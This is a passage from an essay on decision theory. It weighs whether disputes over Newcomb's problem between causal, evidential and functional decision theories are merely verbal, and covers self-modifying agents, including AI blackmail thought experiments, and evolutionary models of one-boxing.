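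That last reply won't convince everyone, because Garfinkel's principle is about single decisions and Bensinger's objection is about the results of always following it. A defender of R_CDT already grants that the policy loses money, but denies that this makes it rational to leave the money on this occasion. Bensinger needs a further argument to show that it does.

Garfinkel and Bensinger lean towards opposite sides, but both see a real conflict, which matters for the several-senses argument. Bensinger adds that the conflict could have practical consequences for people. If someone learned to copy human minds, we could face our own copies in a prisoner's dilemma. People who followed CDT would then defect against their copies, leaving both much worse off.

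### What is left if we ban the word?

Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some expression means. His test is to ban the expression and its undisputed synonyms, then see whether the two sides can still state a disagreement that was part of the original one. For example, two people arguing about whether free will is compatible with determinism might stop using the words "free will". If they still disagree about moral responsibility, their dispute was more than verbal. If they agree about responsibility and everything else that seemed relevant, it was probably verbal.

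Suppose Ann is a one-boxer, Bea is a two-boxer, and neither may use "should", "ought", "rational" or related words. Following Chalmers, we can give them new words instead. You should-c do whatever causes the best outcome, should-n do whatever would be the best news, and should-p follow whatever policy would have done best. Ann and Bea agree that you should-c take both boxes, and that you should-n and should-p take one. They also agree about the predictor's record and about what is likely to be in the box. They seem to have nothing left to disagree about, as we would expect if the several-senses argument is right.

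Chalmers makes one exception, which may apply here. If a language had only one moral word, such as "good", banning it could leave people unable to state their moral disputes, but this wouldn't show that the disputes had been verbal. He expects such cases to be rare in English and to arise only for words that express especially primitive concepts. "Should", in the sense that matters to someone deciding what to do, is plausibly such a word. Ann and Bea can't restate their disagreement without it, but this may be because no other word expresses the same concept.

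The test doesn't decide the matter, so it helps to ask what difference the answer makes, as Chalmers also suggests. It makes no difference whether the man goes round the squirrel. Once James's friends accept both senses of the phrase, they have nothing left to dispute. But after Ann and Bea have accepted the whole table, each still has to choose. Ann takes one box and Bea takes two, and each would advise a friend to do as she does. They both want the same thing, money, so their disagreement isn't a difference in taste, as it would be if one ordered tea and the other coffee.

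Many everyday uses of "should" are relative to a goal. You should take the train if you want to arrive early, and the bus if you want to save money. A traveller who knows both facts can decide by considering which she wants more. Someone facing Newcomb's problem can't decide this way, because supporters of every theory already assume that she cares only about money. If she asks which of the three questions she should act on, a defender of the several-senses argument has to say that this "should" is ambiguous too. Acting on the question about causes would cause her to get more money, while acting on the question about news would be better news. The defender would have to give the same kind of answer each time she asked again, so she would get several true statements but no advice on what to do.

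This is a serious weakness in the argument, but it doesn't prove that she is overlooking a correct answer, because a person can need an answer even when there isn't one.

Some disputes about Newcomb's problem may still be verbal, though Chalmers stresses that this depends on who is arguing and what else they agree about. If Bea calls leaving the thousand in the transparent box "irrational" but says she would train herself to do it, and an engineer calls it "rational" because he wants his machine to do it, they may agree about everything either of them cares about. Christiano's diagnosis fits that pair well, but not two people who are both standing at the boxes and asking what to do.

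### If there are no facts about what anyone should do

Garfinkel considers the possibility, which he calls normative anti-realism, that there are no facts about what is rational. Nobody could then give the agent a correct answer. No criterion would be correct, including R_CDT and R_UDT, and he remarks that there would be even less reason to study the philosophers' debate.

This contradicts the conclusion of the several-senses argument, though it might seem to support it. If no criterion is correct, it is false that each theory is right about what one should do. The only claims left are ones nobody ever denied, such as that two-boxing causes the agent to get more and that one-boxing is better news.

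A relativist could do better by saying that "should" is always short for "should according to a certain decision theory", much as "tall" is short for "tall for an academic" or "tall for a basketball player". In Chalmers's example, one person says that Michael Jordan is tall and another says he isn't, and both may be right because they are comparing him with different groups. On this view, Ann's "You should take one box" and Bea's "You should take both" could both be true.

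Charlow (2018), in *Decision-theoretic relativity in deontic modality*, accepts much of this but not the last step. He starts from the principle that an account of what "ought" means shouldn't settle any question on which competent speakers can disagree. Some competent speakers accept CDT and others accept EDT, so neither theory can be part of the word's meaning.

One objection is that "water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew any chemistry, so "ought" might likewise be tied to one decision theory without our knowing which. Charlow answers with a story set in 1784, just after Henry Cavendish published his experiments on the composition of water. Two people who know of the results, but not yet what they show, flatly disagree about whether the liquid in a glass is water. Both are speaking irresponsibly, because neither can yet know what substance the word refers to. By contrast, when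 two advisers disagree about which bets someone ought to accept on an urn with unknown proportions of some colours, one of them may be wrong about what to do, but neither seems to be guessing at what a word refers to.

Charlow concludes that "ought" is relative to a decision theory, but in a different way from "tall". Someone who judges that you ought to take both boxes relies on a method for choosing based on information and priorities, and her sentence expresses her acceptance of that method. This is a form of expressivism, a family of views on which normative language expresses a speaker's commitments rather than describing facts. Ann and Bea can then mean the same thing by "ought" and still disagree, since nobody can follow both their methods when choosing here. Charlow takes no position on whether there is a fact about which of them is right. On this view, even someone who doubts that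 there are such facts can hold that CDT and EDT are rivals.

### One "should" made from two theories

Other philosophers give both CDT and EDT a place in a single account of rational choice. Bales (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, argues that it is indeterminate what counts as rationally permissible, and that EDT and CDT are each one way of making the notion precise. Similarly, we could draw the line for baldness at various numbers of hairs, and a man may be bald on some ways of drawing it and not on others. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is permissible if we make the notion precise with EDT and impermissible if we do so with CDT.

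This claim is more modest than the one the several-senses argument makes. Bales uses a single notion of permissibility that doesn't settle this case, rather than a separate sense in which each verdict is plainly true. The notion does settle other cases, such as that of the student from the first section, who should study for her exam on either sharpening. And if you could also take the opaque box alone and then burn a dollar, without affecting the prediction, that would be wrong on both sharpenings, since taking the opaque box and keeping the dollar is better by a dollar.

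It is not obvious how to choose when options are indeterminately permissible. In Newcomb's problem, each option is permissible on one sharpening and impermissible on the other, so this status alone doesn't settle whether to take one box or both. In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, Bales gives a counterexample to two existing answers and proposes two of his own.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also combines the theories, but he wants a definite verdict. He is impressed by Arif Ahmed's cases in which CDT seems to go wrong. In one, you must either raise your arm or keep it down, and either way you are betting on the proposition P that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, makes it inevitable that you keep your arm down.

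| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| You raise your arm | Win 10 dollars | Lose 1 dollar |
| You keep it down | Win 1 dollar | Lose 10 dollars |

You are certain that the past and the laws determine everything you do, so you are certain that P is true exactly when you keep your arm down. If you raise it you will lose a dollar, and if you keep it down you will win one. But you can't affect the past or the laws, and raising your arm pays nine dollars more whether P is true or false. Under the usual forms of CDT you therefore raise it. Ahmed and Kment think this is a mistake.

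Kment proposes that you evaluate your options twice, using EDT on the assumption that facts outside your influence determine your action, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. You then take a weighted average, with weights that depend on your beliefs about whether such facts determine what you do. His theory agrees with CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem and disagrees about others. Whether or not he has the weights right, his proposal offers an alternative to giving "should" more than one meaning. People may be drawn to both theories because both help answer the same question.

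Nozick eventually also held a view of this type. He proposed that CDT and EDT both have normative force, and that an agent should weight each according to its force.

### Betting on a theory

A person might instead assign each theory a probability of being correct. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) considers an altruist who does this and faces a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if the predictor expected the altruist to take only B, and is empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, then under EDT the expected value of taking only B is 9.9 lives and that of taking both is 1.1, so taking only B is better by 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both is better by one life.

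MacAskill and colleagues argue that someone who isn't sure which theory is correct has reason to hedge. She should consider how much is at stake under each theory as well as how probable each theory is. One way is to weight each theory's expected values by her credence in that theory. She can put these values on the same scale because CDT and EDT agree about how good each outcome is and disagree only about which probabilities to use. By this method, she should take B alone if her credence in EDT is above about 10 per cent.

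The Wager adds other people. The universe is probably very large, and may contain many agents similar enough to her that her choice is evidence about theirs. Suppose a thousand of them, including her, face the same boxes and are sure to choose alike. The difference between the options grows to 8,800 lives under EDT, but is still one life under CDT, because her choice has no effect on theirs. A credence in EDT of about one in 9,000 is now enough to favour the option it recommends. (Correlations don't always raise the stakes. If your evil twin gives half as much to an equally harmful cause whenever you give to a good one, the stakes fall by half.) MacAskill and colleagues conclude that an altruist who is unsure between the theories should typically act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. The same reasoning applies to FDT.

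None of this makes sense if each theory is right under its own meaning of "should", since there would then be nothing to be unsure about. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which, before you choose, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000. According to its blurb, our descendants have found the correct decision theory and can prove it to anyone's satisfaction. The book costs five dollars to read, and you will forget its contents once you have chosen. It would seem reckless not to pay when so many lives are at stake. But a person who accepted the several-senses argument would expect to learn nothing from the book, because she already knows which act would cause the better outcome, which would be better news and which policy would have done best.

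The example shows how far her argument is from the way most people think about the problem, since they treat the choice between the theories as something they could get wrong. It doesn't refute her, because she may reply that nobody could write such a book, and that our wish to read it shows only that we aren't yet certain of her argument.

MacAskill and colleagues leave some problems with hedging open. If you are unsure about decision theories, you will probably also be unsure how to choose under that uncertainty, and then how to deal with that second uncertainty, with no obvious place to stop. They also have trouble explaining which "ought" they mean when they write that you ought to hedge. In ethics, one can distinguish what you morally ought to do from what it is rational to do when you are unsure about morality. In decision theory, the original "ought" is already the rational one, so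 they may need a further sense that is relative to your uncertainty about decision theories. "Ought" would then have more than one meaning, but the new meaning would be useful only to someone who thinks that CDT and EDT give competing answers under the old one.

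## Would rival theories tell you to build the same agent?

The rival theories disagree about what to do in front of the boxes, but if they all favour building an agent that one-boxes, an engineer can build it without knowing which theory is correct about what agents should do. Garfinkel similarly doubted that the choice between R_CDT and R_UDT made much practical difference to the design of AI systems, since both seem to favour systems that leave the thousand dollars even in the transparent problem. He is right about a large class of cases, but there are exceptions, which depend on what the predictor looked at before making her forecast.

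### Why a two-boxer would turn herself into a one-boxer

Suppose a CDT agent learns today that a predictor will examine her tomorrow and play Newcomb's problem with her on Friday. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. If the agent changes nothing, she will take both boxes on Friday, because by then her choice can't affect what is in them. The predictor will notice this tomorrow and probably leave the opaque box empty, so she can expect 11,000 dollars. But if she rewrites herself today so that she will take one box, the predictor will notice that instead and probably fill the box, so she can expect 990,000. Because rewriting herself before the examination would help cause the box to be full, CDT implies that she should do it, even if it costs her up to 979,000 dollars.

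Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to one-boxing if you can do so before the prediction. By committing, he means turning your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making any further decision. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) explains why a resolution isn't enough, using an early version of the hitchhiker problem. Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in the desert at midnight, and he promises a stranger a large reward for driving him home. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he won't pay. He therefore can't even decide to pay, because nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. The stranger sees this and drives on, and Parfit would have to become a different sort of person to get the lift.

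Commitment is easier for an AI with access to its own source code, as Yudkowsky points out in the blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. If the AI expects to meet problems of this kind but doesn't know which ones, it needs a general disposition that does well on them.

EDT agents have reason to change themselves too. In the transparent problem, an EDT agent would take both boxes once she saw the million, but beforehand she would rather be someone who leaves the thousand. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give another example in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. She sends the AI a message asking for 100 million dollars only if either there is no scandal and she predicts that it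 will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. The message explains this rule. An EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. But an AI that pays when asked loses 100.2 million dollars on average, compared with 0.6 million for one that refuses. Before any message arrives, an EDT agent would therefore choose to become one that refuses.

Whether a CDT agent would rewrite herself to cooperate can depend on when she gets the chance. Soares and Fallenstein describe one who will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If she can rewrite herself before the copying, she makes herself cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too and she will get 2 instead of 1. If her first chance comes after the copying, she doesn't, even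 though her preferences are the same, because rewriting herself would no longer change the copy.

### One predictor last week and another tomorrow

Suppose two infallible predictors will each play Newcomb's problem with a CDT agent on Friday. One scanned her last week and has already prepared the boxes. The other will scan her tomorrow. She can rewrite herself today, with a separate instruction for each game.

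She writes "take one box" for the game with tomorrow's predictor, since this will cause the predictor to fill that box. Nothing she writes today can affect the box that last week's predictor prepared, so she writes "take both" for that game. But last week's predictor worked out from the scan that she would rewrite herself this way, and left the box empty.

| Agent | Against last week's predictor | Against tomorrow's predictor | Total in dollars |
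|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent who never rewrites herself | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| CDT agent who rewrites herself today | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Agent who one-boxes against both | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

A defender of CDT can accept these totals and reply that the CDT agent has no way to get the second million by today, because last week's box is empty and an instruction to leave the thousand would only make her poorer. Under EDT, the same agent would write "take one box" for both games, provided she hasn't looked inside the box, because writing it would be excellent evidence that last week's predictor had filled it. Under FDT and UDT, she would also one-box in both. The theories therefore disagree about which instructions to write, just as they disagree about which boxes to take.

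The separate instruction for last week's predictor is worth only a thousand dollars to the CDT agent, but being able to write it costs her almost a million. If she had to use one instruction for both games, she would choose one-boxing, because under CDT it is worth qM + M and two-boxing is worth only qM + 2k, where q is her credence that last week's box is full. Last week's predictor would have foreseen this and filled the box, so she would leave with two million dollars.

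The rewritten agent follows a rule called "son-of-CDT". In Soares and Fallenstein's formulation, a CDT agent who rewrites herself at time t will from then on do whatever would have been best according to the causal relations as they stood at t. She does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t but still does badly in those that began earlier. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT* adds that any further agents she builds will also treat t as special.

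The dividing line is causal, however, and not always temporal. If a predictor makes her forecast tomorrow but uses only last week's scan, the agent will two-box against her, since nothing the agent does today can change the scan. Bensinger suggested that someone who adopted the rule at 20 would cooperate with friends who had come to think like her since then, but would ignore any resemblance that went back to their childhood. Garfinkel replied that she would ignore the later resemblance too, because changing only herself doesn't cause her friends to cooperate. He seems to be right, unless her example influences them or they can tell that she has changed.

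### Blackmail with an old copy of the code

Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem involves much larger losses. A researcher has a wealthy AI's original source code and can use it to predict what the AI will do. She could release a virus that would cost her and the AI $150 million each, unless the AI pays her $100 million to deactivate it. She is risk-averse and will release the virus only if she is confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this, and after she obtains the code but before she decides, it can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay.

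An AI that would install the patch loses nothing, because the researcher can work this out from the original code and so never releases the virus. But a CDT agent declines the patch, because the researcher bases her forecast on the old code and installing the patch now has no effect on what she finds there. Let r be the AI's probability that she will release the virus. The AI expects to lose 100r million dollars without the patch and 150r million with it, so it expects the patch to do harm whenever r is above zero. If the AI is certain that the researcher's model of it declines the patch, it is also certain that she will release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would then pay 49 million dollars to avoid being patched. Including the 100 million it later pays the researcher, it loses 149 million.

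In ordinary blackmail, the researcher reads the AI's current code, so a CDT agent can protect itself by rewriting that code before she sees it. In Retro Blackmail, she reads the original code, so rewriting offers no protection once that code exists. The CDT agent would therefore decline to rewrite itself, even if it had the chance before she obtained any code.

Soares and Fallenstein use the case against the view that programmers can leave decision theory to the AI because it will correct its own faults. A CDT agent would correct some of its faults, but it would resist correcting this one. The programmers are better placed than the AI because the original code they are still writing will affect the researcher's forecast. Even programmers who accept CDT therefore have reason to build an AI that refuses to pay. If they instead build a CDT agent and expect it to improve itself, they will get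 an agent that follows son-of-CDT and pays.

### Is it a defect in a theory to recommend its own replacement?

Causal decision theory tells agents who expect to meet predictors to stop choosing as it recommends. In *Understanding Trust*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski takes this to be a fault, and says that a decision theory which recommends switching to another is "in some sense inconsistent". The philosopher David Gauthier went further, as Darwall (1986) explains in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*. He argued that it is rational to accept "constrained maximization", which requires agents to keep mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and to maximise their own utility everywhere else, and he concluded from this that it is the true theory.

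Parfit rejects both the charge and the inference. He discusses the Self-interest Theory, on which it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you, but most of his argument also applies to CDT. One of his examples, which involves no predictor, is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she sometimes works until she collapses and is then depressed for a while. If happiness is what makes her life go well, she acts irrationally when she overworks. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be even less happy, so it would be irrational for her to change. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

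In another example, an armed robber threatens to shoot Parfit's children one by one unless he opens his safe. If he opens it, the robber will probably kill them all anyway to avoid leaving witnesses. Parfit drinks a drug that makes him briefly insane, then begs the robber to go on torturing him. Threats no longer work, and the robber's best option is to flee. On any plausible theory, Parfit was rational to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. So a correct theory can recommend that you make yourself act irrationally.

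Parfit also replies directly to Gauthier's inference. Suppose the Self-interest Theory implies that we should make ourselves believe that it is rational to keep our promises even when doing so is worse for us. If the theory is true, that belief contradicts it and is therefore false. If the theory is false, its recommendation isn't evidence for anything. A theory that implies we should disbelieve it is self-effacing, but Parfit insists that "to be self-effacing is not to be self-defeating". We want a theory of rationality to be true, and we can't assume that believing the true theory will be good for us.

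Parfit's defence answers the charge of inconsistency, because a CDT agent who rewrites herself is doing what CDT recommends and gets the best result she can still cause. Supporters of FDT and UDT also have to accept some self-effacement. Yudkowsky imagines a being that rewards people for describing their options in English and choosing the one that comes last in the alphabet. People who make the same choice for a different reason get nothing. If the reward were large enough, every theory would recommend adopting that rule.

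But Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, not to how they reason. A critic of CDT can therefore object more narrowly that a theory shouldn't recommend its own replacement when other people respond only to the agent's choices. The robbery case doesn't answer this objection, because the robber is responding to general madness.

Parfit has a third example that comes closer. Two people share a desert island, and one has enslaved the other by threatening to blow it up. The slave makes himself into someone who always ignores threats and believes that it is rational to do so. This frees him, until his former master forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. He refuses, and they both die. Parfit concludes that the refusal was irrational, although it was rational to acquire the belief that led to it. Many readers will agree,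 but a supporter of UDT can reply that ignoring threats was the best policy and that the explosion was an unlikely bad result of it. The example relies on the kind of judgement about single acts that she already rejects in the transparent Newcomb problem. Gauthier wasn't persuaded either, and Parfit (2001) tried again to refute him in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*.

Bensinger objects to the replacement itself, son-of-CDT. It sometimes requires an agent to make things definitely worse for herself, as when she leaves the thousand in a transparent box, so it lacks the feature that made CDT attractive, and it still earns less than UDT. Garfinkel replies that this comparison of earnings depends on a way of counting that a causal decision theorist rejects. If we count only what adopting a rule would cause, son-of-CDT is by definition the best rule available to her. He also thinks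 that a criterion of rightness can be correct even if the procedure it recommends is ugly. He gives CDT's self-effacement little weight, since few philosophers reject utilitarianism merely because people may get better results by not reasoning as utilitarians. This seems fair. Bensinger's objection to son-of-CDT has some force, but it depends on an intuition that defenders of CDT don't share.

### How far does the agreement about design extend?

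Garfinkel later became less sure that the theories agree about how to build AI systems. He still thought they all favour systems that one-box, and that anyone building twins should make them cooperate. But he suspected the theories might disagree in other cases of cooperation between agents who can't affect one another, and said he had no settled view.

He also distinguished between building an agent and being one. An engineer who accepts CDT and wants both of her twin AIs to do well should make them cooperate, because her design determines what both do. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, each then gets 2 instead of 1. But a twin who already exists and accepts CDT should commit herself only to a rule under which she defects, because her commitment has no effect on the other twin.

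Rival theories can recommend different designs before either agent exists if the engineer herself is in the twin's position. Suppose two engineers who think very much alike work in separate countries, and each builds one agent. The agents will meet once, in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, and neither can examine the other. Under CDT each engineer builds a defector, because it scores one point more than a cooperator whatever the other engineer does. If one engineer is 90 per cent confident that the other will choose the same design, then under EDT she values a cooperator at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a defector at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so she builds a cooperator. Under FDT and UDT she also builds a cooperator if the two engineers' designs come from the same reasoning.

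The rival theories agree on which agent to build when the design will cause the prediction, as when a predictor examines the finished agent or reads code the engineer can still change. This covers most of the examples people use to argue that every theory favours building one-boxers. It doesn't cover predictions based on something the engineer can no longer affect, such as an old copy of the code or a study of the engineer herself. In those cases, she has to side with one of the theories to choose a design.

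## Would evolution select one-boxers?

An engineer whose design can't influence the prediction has to side with one decision theory or another, but under natural selection, the types of agent that leave more offspring become more common, whatever anyone thinks of their reasons. So we can ask what would happen to one-boxers and two-boxers in a population that faced Newcomb's problem in every generation, with dollars representing offspring. The answer depends less on how often the predictor is right than on what she bases her predictions on.

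### A predictor who reads individuals

Biologists often model selection with the replicator dynamics, equations in which a type's share of the population grows when it scores above average and shrinks when it scores below. Let x be the share of one-boxers, and suppose children inherit their parent's type. If one-boxers score f₁ and two-boxers score f₂, the average score is xf₁ + (1 − x)f₂. One-boxers beat this by (1 − x)(f₁ − f₂), so their share grows at the rate x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂).

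Suppose the predictor examines each agent and reads her type correctly with probability p. One-boxers then average pM and two-boxers average (1 − p)M + k, so the growth rate is

x(1 − x)[(2p − 1)M − k].

This is positive when p is above 0.5005, which is also the accuracy above which EDT recommends one-boxing. The part in square brackets doesn't contain x, so one-boxers spread however rare they are at first.

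If p is 0.9, one-boxers average 900,000 dollars and two-boxers 101,000. The ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers then rises almost ninefold in each generation, so one-boxers go from one in a million to a majority in seven generations. If p is 0.51, the averages are 510,000 and 491,000 dollars, and the same change takes about 364 generations. It would take longer still if most of an agent's offspring did not depend on its winnings, but the one-boxers' share would still grow.

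### A predictor who knows only the average

Some philosophers have doubted that anyone could face Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) quotes J. L. Mackie, who in 1977 asked for a fully described case in which a rational agent could have the probabilities the problem requires. The paper responds by analysing how a predictor could become accurate by examining the participants. How the predictor does this also matters in a model of selection, because a population can evolve towards one-boxing under one predictor and towards two-boxing under another with an equally good record.

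Suppose the predictor can't tell individuals apart. She knows only the share of one-boxers, x, and fills each opaque box with probability x. If a full opaque box holds M and the transparent box holds k (1,000 dollars), one-boxers average xM and two-boxers average xM + k. The share of one-boxers therefore changes at the rate −kx(1 − x), and two-boxers take over.

As two-boxers spread, they make everyone poorer, including themselves. Average earnings are xM + (1 − x)k, which falls from 1,000,000 dollars when everybody one-boxes to 1,000 when nobody does. The decline is slow at first because an extra thousand dollars is a small advantage when agents already earn nearly a million, so the share of two-boxers grows by only about 0.1 per cent per generation. They need some 13,000 generations to go from one in a million to half the population, but fewer than 700 more to reach 99 per cent.

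When 99 per cent of the population one-boxes, about 98 per cent of this predictor's forecasts are correct. But she is right about nearly all the one-boxers and almost none of the two-boxers, and both types are equally likely to find a full box. Let a be the probability that a one-boxer's box is full and b the probability that a two-boxer's is. One-boxers spread when (a − b)M > k, so with the usual sums a must exceed b by more than 0.001. The difference a − b is 2p − 1 if the predictor is right with probability p about each type, and zero if she knows only the population average.

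The predictor doesn't need to know much about individuals. If she can read one agent in fifty and relies on the average for the rest, a − b is 0.02, and one-boxers earn $20,000 − $1,000 = $19,000 more than two-boxers.

### Two-boxers in disguise

A predictor who reads individuals has to rely on an observable sign, such as a facial expression, which a two-boxer might learn to fake. Suppose a perfect disguise costs 400 dollars. If an agent looks like a one-boxer, the predictor fills their box with probability y, the share of true one-boxers among the agents who look like one. She leaves everyone else's box empty.

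| True one-boxers among those who look like one | One-boxer earns | Disguised two-boxer earns | Undisguised two-boxer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1,000,000 | 1,000,600 | 1,000 |
| 50 per cent | 500,000 | 500,600 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 per cent | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A disguised two-boxer always earns 600 dollars more than a one-boxer, because she finds a full box equally often and takes an extra 1,000 dollars, while her disguise costs 400. As the mimics spread, an honest face becomes weaker evidence of one-boxing, and the predictor fills fewer boxes. Once y drops below 0.0004, a disguise is no longer worth its cost. Undisguised two-boxers then take over, and everyone earns 1,000 dollars. If mutation produces a few one-boxers after the mimics have died out, the predictor can trust their faces again and the cycle can restart.

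A two-boxer who disguises herself as a one-boxer gets the million plus an extra 1,000 dollars, so she earns less than a real one-boxer if the disguise costs more than 1,000 dollars. A mimic who paid 5,000 dollars for her disguise would still earn far more than an ordinary two-boxer, but one-boxers would eventually displace her.

The disguise also has to be nearly perfect. If the predictor sees through it with probability d, and appearances are otherwise reliable, a mimic whose disguise costs nothing earns (1 − d)M + k on average, which is less than a million once d exceeds 0.001. Mimics are a much greater threat when the transparent box holds a large sum compared with the million. If it held 300,000 dollars, the predictor would have to catch more than three mimics in ten to keep their average earnings below a million.

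### When predictors evolve too

So far the predictor has been a fixed part of the environment. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) model two populations, predictors and "predictees", whose members meet at random and play a version of the problem. In indirect evolution, agents choose by calculating expected utilities. Selection acts on how they calculate, according to the results of their choices, so it affects the choices only indirectly.

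The predictees come in two types. Some one-box because they use what Albert and Heiner call the Backtracking Principle, taking their own predictability into account when working out expected utilities. The others use the Disconnection Principle, which ignores predictability, and they two-box. A predictor can observe a predictee's type and so forecast her choice. Albert and Heiner conclude that, given this predictability, evolution favours backtracking. With the usual sums and perfectly reliable predictors, backtrackers do better, since a lone backtracker among two-boxers would leave with a million dollars and a lone two-boxer among backtrackers with a thousand.

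They add a causal analysis to show that the result doesn't rest on unusual causal assumptions. An agent's choice doesn't have to affect the earlier prediction, because her type can influence both. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, draws the problem this way, with arrows from the agent's disposition to both her act and the prediction. A causal decision theorist can accept both this diagram and the result.

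The result assumes that predictees are predictable and leaves open whether they would stay that way. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises the general concern that indirect-evolution models typically place artificial restrictions on the strategies agents can use. A contest between two observable types leaves out mimics that look like one-boxers but two-box, and these could undermine the result. The result may also depend on what predictors gain by inspecting predictees.

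Suppose the drivers in Parfit's hitchhiker gain 900 dollars by rescuing a traveller who pays and lose 100 by rescuing one who doesn't. A driver can spend 20 dollars to find out which kind she has met. Inspecting saves her 100 dollars whenever the traveller wouldn't pay, so it is worthwhile only if more than a fifth of travellers are non-payers. If there are fewer, drivers who rescue everybody do better than drivers who inspect, and become more common. Non-payers then get home and keep their thousand dollars, so they spread too. Once more than a fifth of travellers are non-payers, inspecting is worthwhile again, and drivers start leaving non-payers to die in the desert.

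Neither kind of traveller takes over. If everybody kept their promises, drivers would have no reason to check, so travellers who break promises could spread. The two populations balance when 80 per cent of travellers would pay and one driver in a thousand inspects. One in a thousand is enough because a traveller's life is worth a million dollars to her, which is a thousand times what she saves by not paying. The proportions may cycle around this balance without settling there.

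### Correlation and Hamilton's rule

Evolution doesn't need a predictor to make a dominated strategy succeed. In the donation game, each of two players can pay 1 to give the other 3. If everyone starts with 1, the scores are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting scores one point more whatever the partner does, just as two-boxing pays 1,000 dollars more whatever is in the opaque box. If players meet at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so defectors take over the population.

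In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1994) argues that when players don't meet at random, the right framework for calculating fitness is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the standard formulation of EDT. A strategy's fitness is a weighted average of its scores against each possible partner. Under random pairing, we weight each score by how common that partner is in the population, a calculation that resembles Savage's. When pairing is correlated, we weight it by how often players of the strategy meet that partner. These weights are conditional probabilities, as in EDT.

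Suppose that 40 per cent of a population cooperates. Half of all players always meet their own type, and the rest draw a partner at random. A cooperator then meets a cooperator with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and a defector meets one with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Cooperators average 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and defectors average 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, so cooperation spreads even though defecting would have been better for each player in every meeting.

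The general condition is one that W. D. Hamilton made famous in biology. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, derives it from Jeffrey's formula. Let R be the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator, minus the probability that a defector does. Cooperators receive the benefit more often than defectors do by the amount R, and they always pay the cost. They therefore do better when

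R × benefit > cost.

This is Hamilton's rule. The example satisfies it because R is 0.5 and 0.5 × 3 is greater than 1, but any R above a third would be enough. For a rare gene that makes its carriers cooperate, R is roughly the players' genetic relatedness, so the gene spreads if full siblings play each other (R = 1/2) but not if half-siblings do (R = 1/4).

The condition for one-boxing, (a − b)M > k, has the same form. The benefit M is the million, the cost k is the forgone thousand, and R is a − b, the extra chance of a full box that goes with being a one-boxer. For a predictor who reads individuals with accuracy p, R is 2p − 1. At 75 per cent accuracy, R is 1/2, so the predictor's treatment of an agent is as closely related to the agent's choice as full siblings are to each other.

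Hamilton stressed that kinship is only one source of this correlation. Altruists might recognise one another, or a gene for altruism might also affect where its carriers choose to live. The second possibility can help one-boxers even when the predictor knows only averages. Suppose she visits two equally large villages, one with 80 per cent one-boxers and the other with 20 per cent, and in each village fills the same percentage of boxes as there are one-boxers. Most one-boxers live where most boxes are full. Across both villages they average 680,000 dollars and two-boxers average 321,000, although inside each village two-boxers average 1,000 more. One-boxers therefore become more common overall for a time. But if nobody moves and no new villages form, two-boxers eventually replace them in both.

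It is easy to go wrong with Hamilton's rule by thinking about one meeting at a time. Skyrms examines a shortcut from a 1971 paper of Hamilton's, in which we add to each score in the table a fraction of the partner's score equal to their relatedness. He applies it to a game between clones in which defectors score 2 against each other and cooperators score 3, while a defector who meets a cooperator scores 7 and leaves her partner with 1. The relatedness of clones is 1, so we add each partner's whole score:

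| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 6 | 8 |
| You defect | 8 | 4 |

Clones only ever meet their own type, so cooperators always score 3, defectors always score 2, and cooperators take over. The table wrongly implies that each strategy does best when it is rare and that the population should settle into a mixture, because its two eights are scores for meetings that never happen. Skyrms notes that Hamilton's original 1964 treatment doesn't make this mistake.

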